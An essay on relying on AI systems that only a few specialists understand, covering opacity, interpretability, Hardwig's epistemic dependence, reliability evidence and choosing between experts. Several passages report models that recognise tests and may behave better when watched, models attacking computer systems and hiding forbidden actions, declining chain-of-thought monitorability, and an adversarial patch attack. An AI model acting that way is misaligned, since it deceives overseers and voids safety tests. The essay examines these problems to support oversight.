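# Depending on AI systems that only a few specialists understand

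## Who understands advanced AI systems, and what they understand

Advanced AI systems are computer programs whose behaviour comes mainly from training on large amounts of data rather than from rules written by programmers. Hospitals, armed forces, government offices and infrastructure operators now use them. Most people who use, buy or regulate these systems cannot assess how they work. They depend on a small number of people who can, many of whom work for the companies that build the systems. People also depend on experts for older technologies such as jet engines, but even the people who build AI systems can explain only part of what those systems do.

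*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) reports that by early 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised more than 1,250 medical devices that use AI, 76% of them in radiology. Suppose a hospital runs one of these programs on a chest scan, the program marks a small shadow as a likely tumour, and the patient asks why. The radiologist can look at the shadow and say whether she agrees, but this explains her judgement rather than the program's. The hospital official who bought the program can cite the maker's accuracy figures and the FDA's authorisation. The maker's engineers know which scans they used for training and how often the program errs. To explain why it marked this shadow, they would have to trace the image through a very large number of numerical settings adjusted by the training process rather than chosen by a person. They might recover some of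 the answer, such as which part of the image weighed most, but probably not all of it.

### Five things a person may understand

Each of these people understands something about the program, and it helps to set the different things apart.

| What a person may understand | A question about the scan reader | Who can typically answer |
|---|---|---|
| How to operate it | What does this warning mean, and when should I ignore it? | Radiologists and other trained users |
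| How its makers trained it | Which patients' scans went into the training, and what did the training reward? | The developer's engineers; outsiders only as far as the company publishes |
| How it behaves under test | How often does it miss a tumour, and in which patients? | The developer's testers, regulators' reviewers, outside evaluators with access |
| What happens inside it | Which internal steps led from this image to this mark? | Researchers who study the insides of networks, and they only in part |
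| How the company decides on its release | Who approved it, on what evidence, and which known faults did they accept? | Managers and safety staff; a regulator, where the law gives it the file |

Competence in one row does not give competence in another. An engineer who trained the model may not know why management released it in March, and the manager who approved the release may never have seen a training run. *Accountable partial understanding* (Dykstra, 2026) gives a similar list for computer security. It separates knowledge of a system's parts, its behaviour and the causes of a failure from three other kinds that matter once software acts with delegated authority: knowing what an operator should do now, what evidence supports trust in the system, and who can justify or reverse its actions.

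Dykstra also gives a hypothetical case that shows how narrow each kind can be. A manufacturer uses AI to help update the software of an automated insulin pump and close a security hole. Tests confirm that the hole is closed, but not that the pump still doses safely when its sensor is noisy, the patient's glucose is low or the connection drops. Test results cover only the conditions that somebody thought to test, so a hospital can't conclude from a pass alone that the pump is safe.

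A specialist is a person with the training and access to assess how a given AI system was built or how it behaves. A non-specialist is anyone who lacks either. Both terms are relative to a system. The radiologist, despite her years of medical training, is a non-specialist about the program on her screen. A professor of machine learning can test a commercial model through its public interface, which makes her a specialist on its behaviour, but she may know little more than a journalist does about its training data and the company's internal deliberations. Nearly all judges, ministers and legislators are non-specialists, as are most users.

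### Three sources of opacity

A system is opaque to a person who cannot follow its workings. The usual account of why this happens comes from Jenna Burrell's *How the machine thinks* (2016), an article about spam filters, credit scoring and other programs that classify and rank. Burrell identified three causes. A company or state may keep the workings secret, the person looking may lack the training to read them, or the difficulty may lie in the nature of machine learning. On the third, Burrell wrote that the mathematics does not fit "the demands of human-scale reasoning", a phrase that *Data over dialogue* (2025) quotes in discussing medical AI. Training searches for settings that produce good results, and those settings need not match concepts that people use.

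Each source calls for its own remedy, and the remedy for secrecy is disclosure. The standard example is COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Its maker treated the method as a trade secret, so when a defendant's challenge reached the Wisconsin Supreme Court in *State v. Loomis* (2016), the court could not verify how the program arrived at its scores. The court still let judges use the scores, provided they came with written warnings and were never the deciding factor. As Rost points out, people were capable of understanding the program. It was a statistical model that predicted reoffending only marginally better than untrained volunteers did, and any reviewer with statistical training could have assessed it, given access. An order to disclose the method would have removed most of the problem.

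Disclosure would have been less help to a judge with no training in statistics. To address this lack of training, *The Tyranny of Data?* (2016) recommended better education in computational thinking and independent experts to advise people affected by a program's decisions. Expert advice is the more practical remedy, since few defendants will learn statistics before they are sentenced. But a defendant who cannot assess the program then depends on the adviser, and must decide whether to believe them.

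When a system is hard to understand because of its nature, neither publication nor schooling is enough. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) points out that people fully competent to understand such a machine in principle may still fail in practice, because it has too many connections for anyone to go through. *The Tyranny of Data?* proposed using simpler models that people can read and accepting some loss of accuracy. That is still sensible for credit scores, but it isn't possible for the large language models behind today's chatbots and AI agents, because no simple, readable model does what they do. The remaining option for these models is research into making them understandable.

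Rost argues that the most capable AI systems bring even stronger forms of opacity. Recent models can detect that they are being tested and behave differently, and when they do, even honest test results mislead readers. An AI system may also take part in its own governance. Full access to a model's internal settings and training records solves neither problem. Rost hypothesises more broadly that oversight comes under more strain as AI systems outstrip their overseers. This hypothesis rests on one analyst's ratings of six governance arrangements. Because the weakest institutions in that sample also oversee some of the strongest systems, the ratings cannot show whether weak institutions or strong systems cause the strain. The finding that models can recognise a test does not depend on those ratings, and specialists have since found signs of this recognition inside a model.

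### How far the specialists themselves can see

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a trained network. Its most ambitious programme was to break a network into components with recognisable meanings and describe how they interact to produce the network's behaviour. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, long pursued that programme. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the company's team had moved over the past year towards work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar turn away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025).

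When two leading teams stop putting a complete explanation first, an outsider can reasonably infer that one is not close. But Lindsey's reasons include urgency as well as difficulty. Models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions that their instructions forbade, and investigators want to know now what led to this behavior. A tool that gives them partial answers this year may be more useful than a full theory later.

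Researchers have some impressive partial tools for reading a model's internal state. While a language model runs, that state consists of long lists of numbers, called activations, that mean nothing to a human reader. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method that trains one copy of a model to turn such a list into a passage of English and a second copy to turn the passage back into the list. The closer the rebuilt list is to the original, the more information the passage must have carried. Anthropic used the method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases in which the model's internal state represented that it was being tested, though its output did not mention this. The training does not directly reward passages for being true or even readable, so the researchers checked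 their findings by other methods, which a hospital or ministry could not do for itself.

Specialists can more easily gain insight into many models by reading their chain of thought, the text a model writes while working towards an answer. This text has always been an imperfect record of a model's reasoning, and it is getting worse. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

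The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before their release, sees the same trend across developers. Its researchers track monitorability, meaning how well an overseer can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence what the system is doing and whether it is working as intended. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that support it are weakening, some faster than they had expected. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) acknowledges that many monitoring methods are also new and their limits poorly understood. One common method is to have a second AI model watch the first, so part of what specialists know about a system's behaviour comes from another system that they cannot fully explain either.

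Some specialists are more optimistic about understanding the insides of networks. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability company, argues that the field gave up too early on studying neurons, the basic units of a network, one at a time. Researchers thought this was hopeless because they believed networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neuron, but Cammarata contends that they misread the evidence. A 2023 OpenAI project could interpret about 1.7% of a model's neurons on its most generous measure. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a more recent model with public weights, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neurons have one main job and only 2–4% remain unexplained. In the companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) report that short descriptions of neurons can be used to predict how they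 will behave.

If this holds up, it is very good news. Cammarata calls it a working hypothesis, and *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a sympathetic commentary by a pseudonymous author, notes that nobody outside the companies knows whether the techniques work on models whose designs are secret. Knowing what most neurons respond to also would not by itself explain why a model gave a particular answer, much as a full list of a ministry's staff and their duties would not explain one of its decisions. For now, specialists know a good deal about how these systems behave under test, and their understanding of what goes on inside is useful but incomplete.

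### What the public thinks it understands

Many non-specialists say they understand AI quite well. In a spring 2025 Ipsos survey of 23,216 adults in 30 countries, reported in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, over half said they had a good understanding of what AI is. Ipsos' *AI Monitor* (2026) put the figure for New Zealand at 72%. These answers have stayed fairly steady since 2022, even though the technology has changed greatly, so they probably measure familiarity more than knowledge. In February, Pew Research Center asked people which technology first came to mind, and the most common answer was chatbots, at 29% (*Americans and AI 2026*). Someone who uses a chatbot every day understands how to operate it, but the Ipsos question does not separate that from the kinds of understanding in the other four rows of the table.

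Feeling familiar with AI has not made people like it. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys with different wordings and found that negative views outnumbered positive ones in all of them. In Pew's survey, 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited, and 9% were more excited than concerned. Specialists are more positive. In a comparison Pew published in April 2025, 47% of the AI experts it questioned were more excited than concerned, against 11% of the public. Public ignorance may not explain the whole gap, because the question is about AI's effect on daily life, and knowing how to train a network gives experts only limited authority on that. Many experts also earn their living from the technology.

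Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini (2026) surveyed 3,488 US adults in June 2026 for *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare*. About 60% were uncomfortable with AI in tasks such as diagnosis and treatment, twice the share who were comfortable, and people largely wanted a human to review what the AI does. That reviewer will usually be someone like the radiologist, who may well catch the program's mistakes, but through her knowledge of lungs rather than of how the program works.

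### Understanding spread over many people

Social epistemology is the branch of philosophy that studies how people gain knowledge through others. One of its basic observations is that knowledge is easier to pass on than understanding. A patient can know that a shadow on her scan is harmless because the radiologist tells her so, but to understand why it is harmless, she would have to grasp the reasons herself.

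A group can nevertheless understand something that no single member fully grasps, but not if everyone assumes that someone else has grasped it. Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, require the understanding to be spread across human members and the group as a whole to be able to check and contest it. They look for people's ability to explain a claim, to challenge and if necessary reject it, and to maintain the skills to do so without relying on one particular AI system.

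The people around the chest scan meet part of this condition. If they talk to one another, the radiologist, the official, the engineers and the managers can together cover operation, training, testing and release, but none of them can fully explain what happened inside the program. Heidari and Mohseni distinguish this from ordinary reliance on experts, where some member of the community has the understanding and others can question that member. When no human understands an output, they argue, questioning people cannot supply the missing understanding. Their argument concerns science, which they say exists partly to understand. A hospital may care more about whether the program finds tumours, and they concede that doctors used general anaesthesia for over a century without a complete account of how it works.

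## Relying on what one cannot check

A patient who goes under general anaesthetic relies for her life on evidence that other people hold. Philosophers call this epistemic dependence: her belief rests on someone else's reasons, which she doesn't have and may be unable to assess. *Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985) is the classic defence of it. Much of the recent philosophy about relying on AI either builds on Hardwig's argument or looks for where it fails.

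### Hardwig's argument

Hardwig imagines two people, A and B, and some proposition p. The argument runs as follows.

1. A has investigated p and has evidence for it, meaning facts or sound arguments that count towards its truth.
2. B has no such evidence, but has good reasons to believe that A does. B may know, for instance, that A has carried out the long and systematic inquiry that p calls for.
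3. Anyone who has good reasons to believe that another person has good reasons to believe p also has good reasons to believe p.
4. So B's belief in p is rational.

The argument depends almost entirely on the third step. Hardwig defends this step even when B has made no inquiry, could never learn how to make one, cannot judge A's evidence and may not even understand it. Hardwig was in this position himself when he believed in relativity, having struggled unsuccessfully with freshman calculus.

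Hardwig argues that it can be rational to believe something on other people's evidence. A complex society knows far more than any one person can learn, so most of what its members believe rests on such evidence. If these beliefs were irrational, people would become less rational as their society discovered more, which Hardwig finds absurd.

B could try to avoid depending on the expert by investigating p herself. With enough talent and time, this may work for one or several topics. It fails as a general policy, because someone who insisted on thinking for herself "across the board" would end up with crude and untested beliefs. B could also ask a second expert about the first, but then she would depend on the second expert too.

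Hardwig allows a layperson to refuse to defer when she has reason to think that the expert has a stake in the answer, is lying or is covering for colleagues. She should give these suspicions more weight than other experts do, because they can test the argument itself and will eventually expose a biased colleague. This exception is large for AI, since many of the people able to assess the systems work for the companies that sell them. When experts disagree, she may be able to rank them with tests like those the philosopher Alvin Goldman has proposed. If she can't rank them, Hardwig advises her to suspend judgement or admit that she is picking a side on some other basis.

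Someone must also have evidence for p itself, since B's reasons concern only A's competence. If A took p on another person's word, and that person did the same, the whole chain is rumour unless it leads to someone who has the evidence. A group can hold that evidence together. Hardwig describes a particle physics paper with 99 authors, who measured some 300,000 events to isolate 47 of interest. Many of them could not have said how a given number in the paper came about. Hardwig suggests that perhaps only the team as a whole knew the result. But the team did have all the evidence, spread among people one could ask.

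### Where the chain ends when the expert is a program

The patient with the chest scan believes her radiologist, who says the shadow is probably a tumour. The radiologist relies partly on the program that marked the shadow, and the engineers cannot fully explain why it did. The reasons for the patient's belief therefore seem to stop at the program. On this reading, they lack a proper foundation, and her belief may not be justified.

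But the claim "when this program marks a shadow, it is right about four times in five" has a chain that ends with people who have evidence in Hardwig's ordinary sense. They ran the program on thousands of scans with known diagnoses and counted how often its marks were right. If their figure holds for scans like hers, the patient has a good reason to take the mark seriously, much as a parent can act on a thermometer reading without knowing how the thermometer works.

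AI can meet Hardwig's requirement, but the evidence is about the program's record rather than this particular shadow. The patient's grounds for relying on the program are only as good as that record. Philosophers disagree about whether a record is enough.

### Trust and reliance

Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, argues that it is not, at least in science. The argument uses a distinction that goes back to the philosopher Annette Baier. Reliance means acting on the expectation that a person or thing will perform as needed. Trust is reliance on someone whom we take to have a commitment or duty and can blame for failing it. A climber relies on her rope and trusts the friend who inspected it. If the rope snaps, she may be disappointed in it, but only the friend can have betrayed her. Some philosophers use "trust" more loosely, to include ropes,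 but the word matters less than whether there is anyone to blame.

Scientists constantly depend on work by colleagues that they cannot check. Koskinen, following a widely shared view, holds that this is acceptable because the colleagues are responsible agents, and because peer review and similar institutions monitor them. Similarly, a biologist who doesn't understand her microscope trusts its builders, who do understand it. But the computations of many AI systems are too fast and complex for any human to know everything that matters to the result, a condition that the philosopher Paul Humphreys named essential epistemic opacity. Nobody can then take full, informed responsibility for such a system, and scientists who use it are relying on it blindly.

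Koskinen illustrates the danger with a 2018 attack on image classifiers. Tom Brown and colleagues designed a small, psychedelic-looking patch that anyone could print and place in a scene. Classifiers given a picture of the scene labeled it a toaster, whatever else was in it. It was not entirely clear why the attack worked.

Ortmann (2025), in *Of opaque oracles*, offers AlphaFold2 as a counterexample. This Google DeepMind program predicts the shape of a protein from the sequence of its building blocks, and no one understands everything it learned in training. But there is very good evidence that it works. Since 1994, research teams have competed in a contest called CASP to predict protein structures without seeing the laboratory results. AlphaFold2 won in 2020, and about two-thirds of its predictions matched the laboratory structures to within experimental error. Ortmann concludes that scientists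 don't need to trust an opaque system as long as somebody has established that it is reliable for the task at hand. They still need to trust the researchers who tested the system, rather than the people who built it.

If we accept AlphaFold's output as knowledge, we may have to change our idea of what scientific knowledge is. *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* (2025) accepts that AlphaFold produces scientific knowledge, and gives up the assumption that such knowledge can never be strongly opaque. On this view, as in Hardwig's suggestion about the physicists, a community can know something that no individual in it knows.

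Peters (2024) gives a different reply in *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, arguing that Koskinen asks too much of responsible people. Parents are responsible for the damage their three-year-old does, though they often don't know why he did it and his brain is more complex than any AI system. Researchers are likewise responsible for their own conclusions, though much of their thinking is hidden from them. According to Peters, taking responsibility for a system requires being able to design, monitor and control it so that it works reliably. Peters also warns that Koskinen's standard could let developers escape responsibility, since a company could claim that nobody understood its product.

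Peters is right about responsibility and right to give the warning, but the example of the child does not fully support the argument. A parent's liability for a toddler gives nobody a reason to believe what the toddler says. Liability determines who pays for a mistake, but a person deciding whether to act on an AI system's output also wants to know how likely a mistake is. Peters's standard includes reliability, so the developer must be able to show that the system is reliable.

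### How to show that an opaque system is reliable

Durán and Formanek have the most developed account of how to do this, which they call computational reliabilism. It adapts an older theory, process reliabilism, on which a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs, whether or not the believer can explain the process. In *Grounds for trust* (2018) they apply the idea to computer simulations. As Koskinen summarises their account, four kinds of evidence can support reliance on an opaque computation:

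- **Verification and validation.** Verification checks that the program carries out the calculation its makers intended. Validation compares its results with the world.
- **Robustness analysis.** Testers vary the inputs or assumptions slightly and see whether the results hold up.
- **A history of successful and unsuccessful uses.** Failures have to be on the record too, or the history is worth little.
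- **Expert knowledge.** People who know the subject judge whether the method and its results make sense.

Each of these sources must itself be reliable. A validation study can mislead if its diagnoses are wrong, and so can a history of use if errors go unreported. There is also less evidence available for trained networks than for simulations. Programmers can verify that the code of a weather simulation solves the equations it starts from, but nobody wrote down the rule by which the scan reader recognises a tumour, so they can't check the network in the same way. Verification can still catch bugs in the software around the network, but evidence that the network itself is reliable has to come mostly from validation.

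London (2019) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* that requiring an accurate diagnostic program to be explainable holds it to a higher standard than the rest of medicine. Doctors already prescribe treatments such as lithium on good evidence of benefit, even though no one can fully explain why they work.

The comparison is persuasive, but it sets a demanding test that many AI products defended with London's argument would fail. Even when a drug does well in a laboratory, doctors want trials in which patients who took it, at a stated dose and for a stated illness, fared better than similar patients who did not, followed by monitoring for side effects. The equivalent for the scan reader would be a trial of what happens to patients when radiologists use it. An accuracy figure from stored scans is not nearly enough, because a radiologist may ignore the program's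 correct marks or accept its false ones.

Each new batch of a drug such as lithium is chemically identical to the one tested in the trial, but a company may update its AI system every few weeks. Someone then has to decide how much of the old evidence still applies.

A doctor may have good evidence that an AI program is reliable and still not know that its output is correct. *The Epistemic Cost of Opacity* argues that opaque AI undermines what doctors know in high-stakes contexts. Even if that is right, it can still be rational for them to act on the program's output. Hardwig thought that knowing something probably takes better reasons than rationally believing it, and doctors have to treat patients based on what they rationally believe.

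### Where a good record stops being good evidence

A track record supports a prediction only if future cases resemble past ones. This can fail even when the program stays the same. Suppose the scan reader catches 90% of tumours and wrongly marks 5% of healthy patients. In a specialist clinic where one patient in five has a tumour, 1,000 scans yield 180 correct marks and 40 false ones, so a mark is right about four times in five. In general screening, where one person in a hundred has a tumour, the same program yields 9 correct marks and about 50 false ones per 1,000 scans, so a mark is right less than one time in six. Even if every number in the original study was correct, a screening patient who heard the clinic's figure would be badly misled about how likely a mark is to be right.

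A doctor who knows some statistics can correct for that change. Other changes are harder to spot. AlphaFold2 attaches an estimate of its own accuracy to each prediction, which helps biologists decide which predictions to rely on. Edmunds, Genc and McGuffin describe a gap between such estimates and measured accuracy. In a later round of CASP, AlphaFold2's estimates varied for models of multi-part proteins that were about equally good. Ortmann's conclusion still holds, since it covers only contexts in which somebody has established reliability. But users need to know whether they are in such a context, and the program's accuracy estimates are an imperfect guide to that.

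Ruling out rare disasters by testing takes a very large number of runs. Suppose testers run a system *n* times without a serious failure. If the true chance of failure on each run is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives a 95% upper bound on the failure rate, which is about 3/*n* when *p* is small. So 3,000 clean runs are enough to conclude, with 95% confidence, that the system fails less than once in a thousand runs. Showing that it fails less than once in a million would take about three million clean runs, all independent and typical of real use.

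This may be tolerable for a system that reads medical scans, since its worst error harms one patient. One failure in a million decisions could be far too many for a system that helps run a power grid, and operators can't learn the failure rate by waiting for blackouts. They need another reason to trust the system, such as an understanding of how it fails or a separate mechanism that limits the damage when it does.

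All this assumes that the system behaves in tests as it does in use. The most capable models can sometimes detect that they are being tested. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, its results do not show how it behaves in use, and more tests of the same kind only make people more confident in a misleading number. London's comparison with lithium does not help here, because being in a clinical trial does not change how the drug itself acts. The evidence then has to come from records of real use, tests that the model cannot recognise, or the partial methods for looking inside it.

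Evidence of reliability is strongest for narrow systems that do the same job many times and whose errors are individually small and soon noticed, and weakest for general-purpose agents with a lot of freedom to act.

### Treating an AI system as an expert

People already defer to human experts whose reasoning they don't understand, so perhaps the rules for doing this well could carry over to AI. Ross (2022) develops this proposal in detail in *AI and the expert*, arguing that people want transparency mainly as a sign of trustworthiness, which can be established in other ways. Patients trust a doctor without following her reasoning because institutions have examined and licensed her and can strike her off.

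Ross adapts Hardwig's conditions into limits on the use of opaque AI in decisions that can seriously help or harm people. The task should be one that neither humans nor transparent models have performed on the scale required, and that no transparent model could practically perform. The system should be opaque because it really cannot be explained in the time available, not because people are unwilling to spend the money to explain it. Ross accepts that these limits would rule out many existing uses. COMPAS, the program that predicts reoffending, would fail them because a simple published formula could do its job.

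The institutional half of the proposal is weaker, as Ross partly concedes. Medical licensing earned its reputation over generations, while AI has a short history that Ross calls "checkered". Ross suggests measuring an AI system's experience in epochs, or passes through its training data. This doesn't work because each epoch shows the system the same examples again, whereas a doctor's years in practice expose her judgement to new patients and to colleagues who see how the patients fare.

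Ross also proposes agreement between models as a substitute for a long history. If several models with different designs and training data reach the same answer, that is a reason to believe it. This is sound in principle, but many of today's leading models learned from much the same text, which may be the only reason they agree. Ross was unsure whether models were varied enough in 2022.

Philosophers also disagree about whether AI systems can be experts at all. Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024) argue in *Experts or Authorities?* that they cannot, because expertise involves understanding, which AI systems lack. They think that a person who has properly mastered such a system can form a hybrid with it that does qualify. Duede (2022) argues in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence* that the principles that entitle scientists to rely on deep learning are philosophically new. Majszak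 and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, defend the analogy between AI and experts against recent criticism by Boisseau. They say that the analogy was meant to show only that AI can be a source of epistemic authority, not that it is an expert, and that one thing might be both an instrument and an expert. Whether a program counts as an expert matters little to someone deciding whether to act on its output, who needs to know how much weight to give that output against her own judgement.

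Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, considers two answers. On the view called preemptionism, the output of a reliable system should replace the user's own reasons. The case for it is simple: if the system is right more often than you are, mixing in your own opinion will usually make things worse. Lange prefers to treat the output as a weighty reason that the user adds to her own. By default she defers to a system of proven reliability, and she withholds or revisits that deference in four situations:

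- The question lies outside the area in which someone has validated the system.
- There is evidence of bias or recurring errors.
- A comparably reliable person or system disagrees.
- She has relevant evidence that the system plausibly did not consider.

An example shows why the last condition matters. Suppose the program is wrong on 50 of 1,000 scans. A radiologist disagrees with it on 100 scans and is right on 40 of them. If she always overrules it, she corrects 40 errors and introduces 60, so the number of errors rises from 50 to 70. If she overrules it only on 20 scans where she has information the program lacks, such as an old injury the patient mentioned, and she is right on 15 of them, the number falls to 40. Overruling a more accurate system reduces errors only where the human is right more often than the system, and having extra information is the best sign of such a case.

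In practice, Lange's rule closely resembles preemptionism with sensible exceptions. It keeps the radiologist engaged, which Lange hopes will keep her skills from declining. But applying it takes abilities that a patient mostly lacks. She may know about her old injury, but she is unlikely to know where the program's validated area ends or whether it has recurring errors unless somebody tells her. Lange also thinks that few current systems would easily qualify for deference, and that narrow medical imaging programs with proper clinical validation come closest.

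### Must someone still understand?

All these proposals could in principle work even if nobody understood the systems any more and people trusted them only for their good record. Heidari and Mohseni argued in October 2026 that this would be a mistake, at least for science, even if AI were more accurate than any human. In reply to Ortmann, they say that reliability may be enough for knowledge but not for understanding.

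An AI system that has been accurate so far may not stay accurate in a new domain, and people cannot confirm that it has by relying only on the system itself. Until people have an independent way to confirm its reliability, someone has to understand enough to check it.

Few physicists could derive the results that their instruments rely on, so one can object that science loses understanding all the time. Heidari and Mohseni answer that when one group stopped doing a task, the understanding usually passed to another, such as toolmakers or teachers, whom one could still question. AI can take over a task, including the checking, and leave nobody who understands it. They compare the four-colour theorem, which Appel and Haken proved in the 1970s by having a computer check more cases than any person could. Mathematicians came to accept the proof partly because humans had designed its strategy and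 understood the program. An AI-generated proof may come with no strategy that a human understands.

Their practical reason has the least force in mathematics. Many of the results that OpenAI released in October 2026 came with proofs that a computer can check line by line, so mathematicians can be sure that a theorem holds before anyone understands why, and they can take their time working that out. No such checker exists for a program that reads scans or helps run a power grid, so having no one who understands it is a safety problem.

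Heidari and Mohseni would allow results that nobody understands, but they propose labelling findings as either verified or understood, and noting wherever an argument depends on one that is only verified. Researchers should first try to understand the findings whose failure would be damaging or hard to reverse, and those on which many others rest. Governments and hospitals could do something similar. A ministry could list the AI systems it depends on and mark those whose failures nobody on its side could diagnose. It would then at least know where to send its few specialists.

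### From one person to everyone

A person can reasonably depend on an AI system that she doesn't understand, and that perhaps nobody fully understands, when four conditions hold. First, competent people with no stake in the result have tested it on cases like hers. Second, her realistic alternatives are worse. Third, she has no sign that her case is unusual or that the system is faulty. Fourth, if the system fails, the failure will come to light and someone will have to answer for it to a body that can question and penalise them. A patient at a good hospital may well meet these conditions without knowing anything about machine learning.

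A society may not be safe even when each of its members has good reason to rely on an AI system. Suppose 1,000 hospitals each use a different program to read scans, and each program has a 1% chance of developing a serious hidden fault in a given year. If the faults arise independently, about ten hospitals will be affected in a typical year, and practically never more than thirty. If all 1,000 hospitals instead use the same program, with the same 1% chance of a fault, then no hospital is affected in 99 years out of 100, and every hospital is affected at once in the remaining year. The average is ten faulty hospitals per year in both cases. Each patient also faces the same 1% risk, so she cannot tell from her own risk whether the hospitals share a program.

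If ten of 1,000 hospitals use a faulty program, the other 990 can take in patients, and investigators can compare results between the two groups. If all 1,000 use it, there are no unaffected hospitals to take patients or provide a comparison, and the fault may go unnoticed for much longer because every second opinion comes from the same program. *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (Messeri and Crockett, 2024) warns of a similar effect in science, where researchers who all adopt the same tools may come to share the same methods and blind spots.

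Hardwig's argument concerns what one person should believe, so it does not cover this problem. If one program is slightly more accurate than its rivals, every hospital has a good reason to buy it, and every patient has a good reason to prefer it. A hospital that keeps a second program in use, or enough radiologists who can read a scan unaided, spends more money and is less accurate on an ordinary day, while most of the benefit goes to other hospitals' patients.

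## How non-specialists can choose which specialists to believe

A health minister who wants to know whether every hospital can safely use the same AI program to read scans will ask specialists, and they may disagree. She doesn't have the training to settle the question by examining the program herself, so she has to decide which specialists to believe.

### The novice/two-expert problem

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked whether a novice can have good reasons to believe one apparent expert more than another who contradicts them, while remaining a novice. He called this the novice/two-expert problem. A novice is someone who has no opinions in a field, or too little confidence in them to judge other people's by them. Hardwig had described a layperson's trust in experts as blind. Goldman was more hopeful, and compared the novice to a juror who hears two eyewitnesses. The juror did not see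 the crime, but can still find out whether each witness was there and how good their eyesight is.

Goldman lists five sources of evidence that a novice might use:

1. the arguments that the experts give for their own views and against each other's
2. agreement from other experts
3. appraisals by people who can judge expertise, including degrees and other credentials
4. the experts' interests and biases
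5. their track records

The first source is hard to use because most steps in an expert's argument are esoteric, meaning that a novice cannot tell whether they are true even if she understands the words. Other steps are exoteric, meaning that she can check them. The minister cannot judge a specialist's claim that retraining the scan reader will not disturb what it has learned about rare tumours, but she can ring the company to check his claim that it tried the program in only two hospitals.

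Goldman thinks that a novice can also learn from how a debate goes. If one expert answers every objection and the other answers none, the first probably knows more. But Goldman warns that polish and quick replies are poor signs of knowledge. Grundmann's essay, also titled *Experts*, gives this criterion almost no weight, because a quack may debate as well as a real expert. The minister would do better to watch the exoteric points. If an expert keeps evading a simple factual question, she has reason to trust him less, however well he speaks.

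Track records may be the novice's best evidence, according to Goldman. A novice who can't answer a question herself may still be able to check an expert's answer later, because a statement that only experts can assess at one time can become one that anyone can assess. Few people today could work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether it happens. Someone who repeatedly gets such predictions right must know something that other people don't. Similarly, a person who can't say what is wrong with her air conditioner can tell whether it works after the engineer leaves. Since the engineer could have tried many things, a string of successful repairs is unlikely to be luck.

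A novice who has checked some experts' track records can extend her confidence to the people those experts train or recommend. Goldman admits that novices often can't get these records. A juror, for instance, cannot leave the courtroom to research the witnesses.

Information about interests is usually easier to find. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies funded by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. The companies' researchers may not have distorted their results, since a company may pay mainly for studies it expects to go well. But a reader who knew only who had paid for a study would still have had good reason to discount a favourable result that a company had funded.

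### What a second opinion is worth

The second source is agreement among specialists. Goldman used Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, to show that the number of experts who agree can mislead. Even so, agreement looks like the simplest source to use. If nine specialists say that a system is safe and one says that it isn't, siding with the nine seems sensible. American courts used a version of this rule from 1923 to 1993. The governing test for scientific testimony was whether the method behind it had gained general acceptance in its field.

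Suppose the minister starts with even odds that a system is safe. Expert X says "safe" with probability 0.9 if it is safe and 0.3 if it is not. Bayes' rule tells her to multiply her odds by the ratio of these two numbers:

odds after X = 1 × (0.9 / 0.3) = 3 to 1

So she should now think it 75% likely that the system is safe. Then a second expert, Y, also says "safe". The probability that both say it is the probability that X does, multiplied by the probability that Y does given that X has. The ratio for the two opinions together therefore splits into two parts:

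[P(X says "safe" | safe) / P(X says "safe" | unsafe)] × [P(Y says "safe" | X does, safe) / P(Y says "safe" | X does, unsafe)]

Suppose a minister has already taken into account specialist X's opinion that an AI system is safe, and then a second specialist, Y, agrees with X. Y's agreement adds support only if Y is more likely to agree with X when X is right than when X is wrong. If Y is equally likely to agree in both cases, Y's opinion gives the minister no further reason to think the system is safe.

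| Second expert | Chance of agreeing with X if the system is safe | Chance of agreeing with X if it is unsafe | Odds after both opinions | Probability that it is safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, and as good as X | 0.9 | 0.3 | 9 to 1 | 90% |
| Follower | 0.8 | 0.8 | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| Partial follower | 0.95 | 0.65 | about 4.4 to 1 | 81% |

The expert in the first row is conditionally independent of X, which means that once we know whether the system is safe, X's opinion gives no further information about Y's. The two opinions can still be related, since two good experts will often agree because both tend to be right. The important question is whether they would also make the same mistakes.

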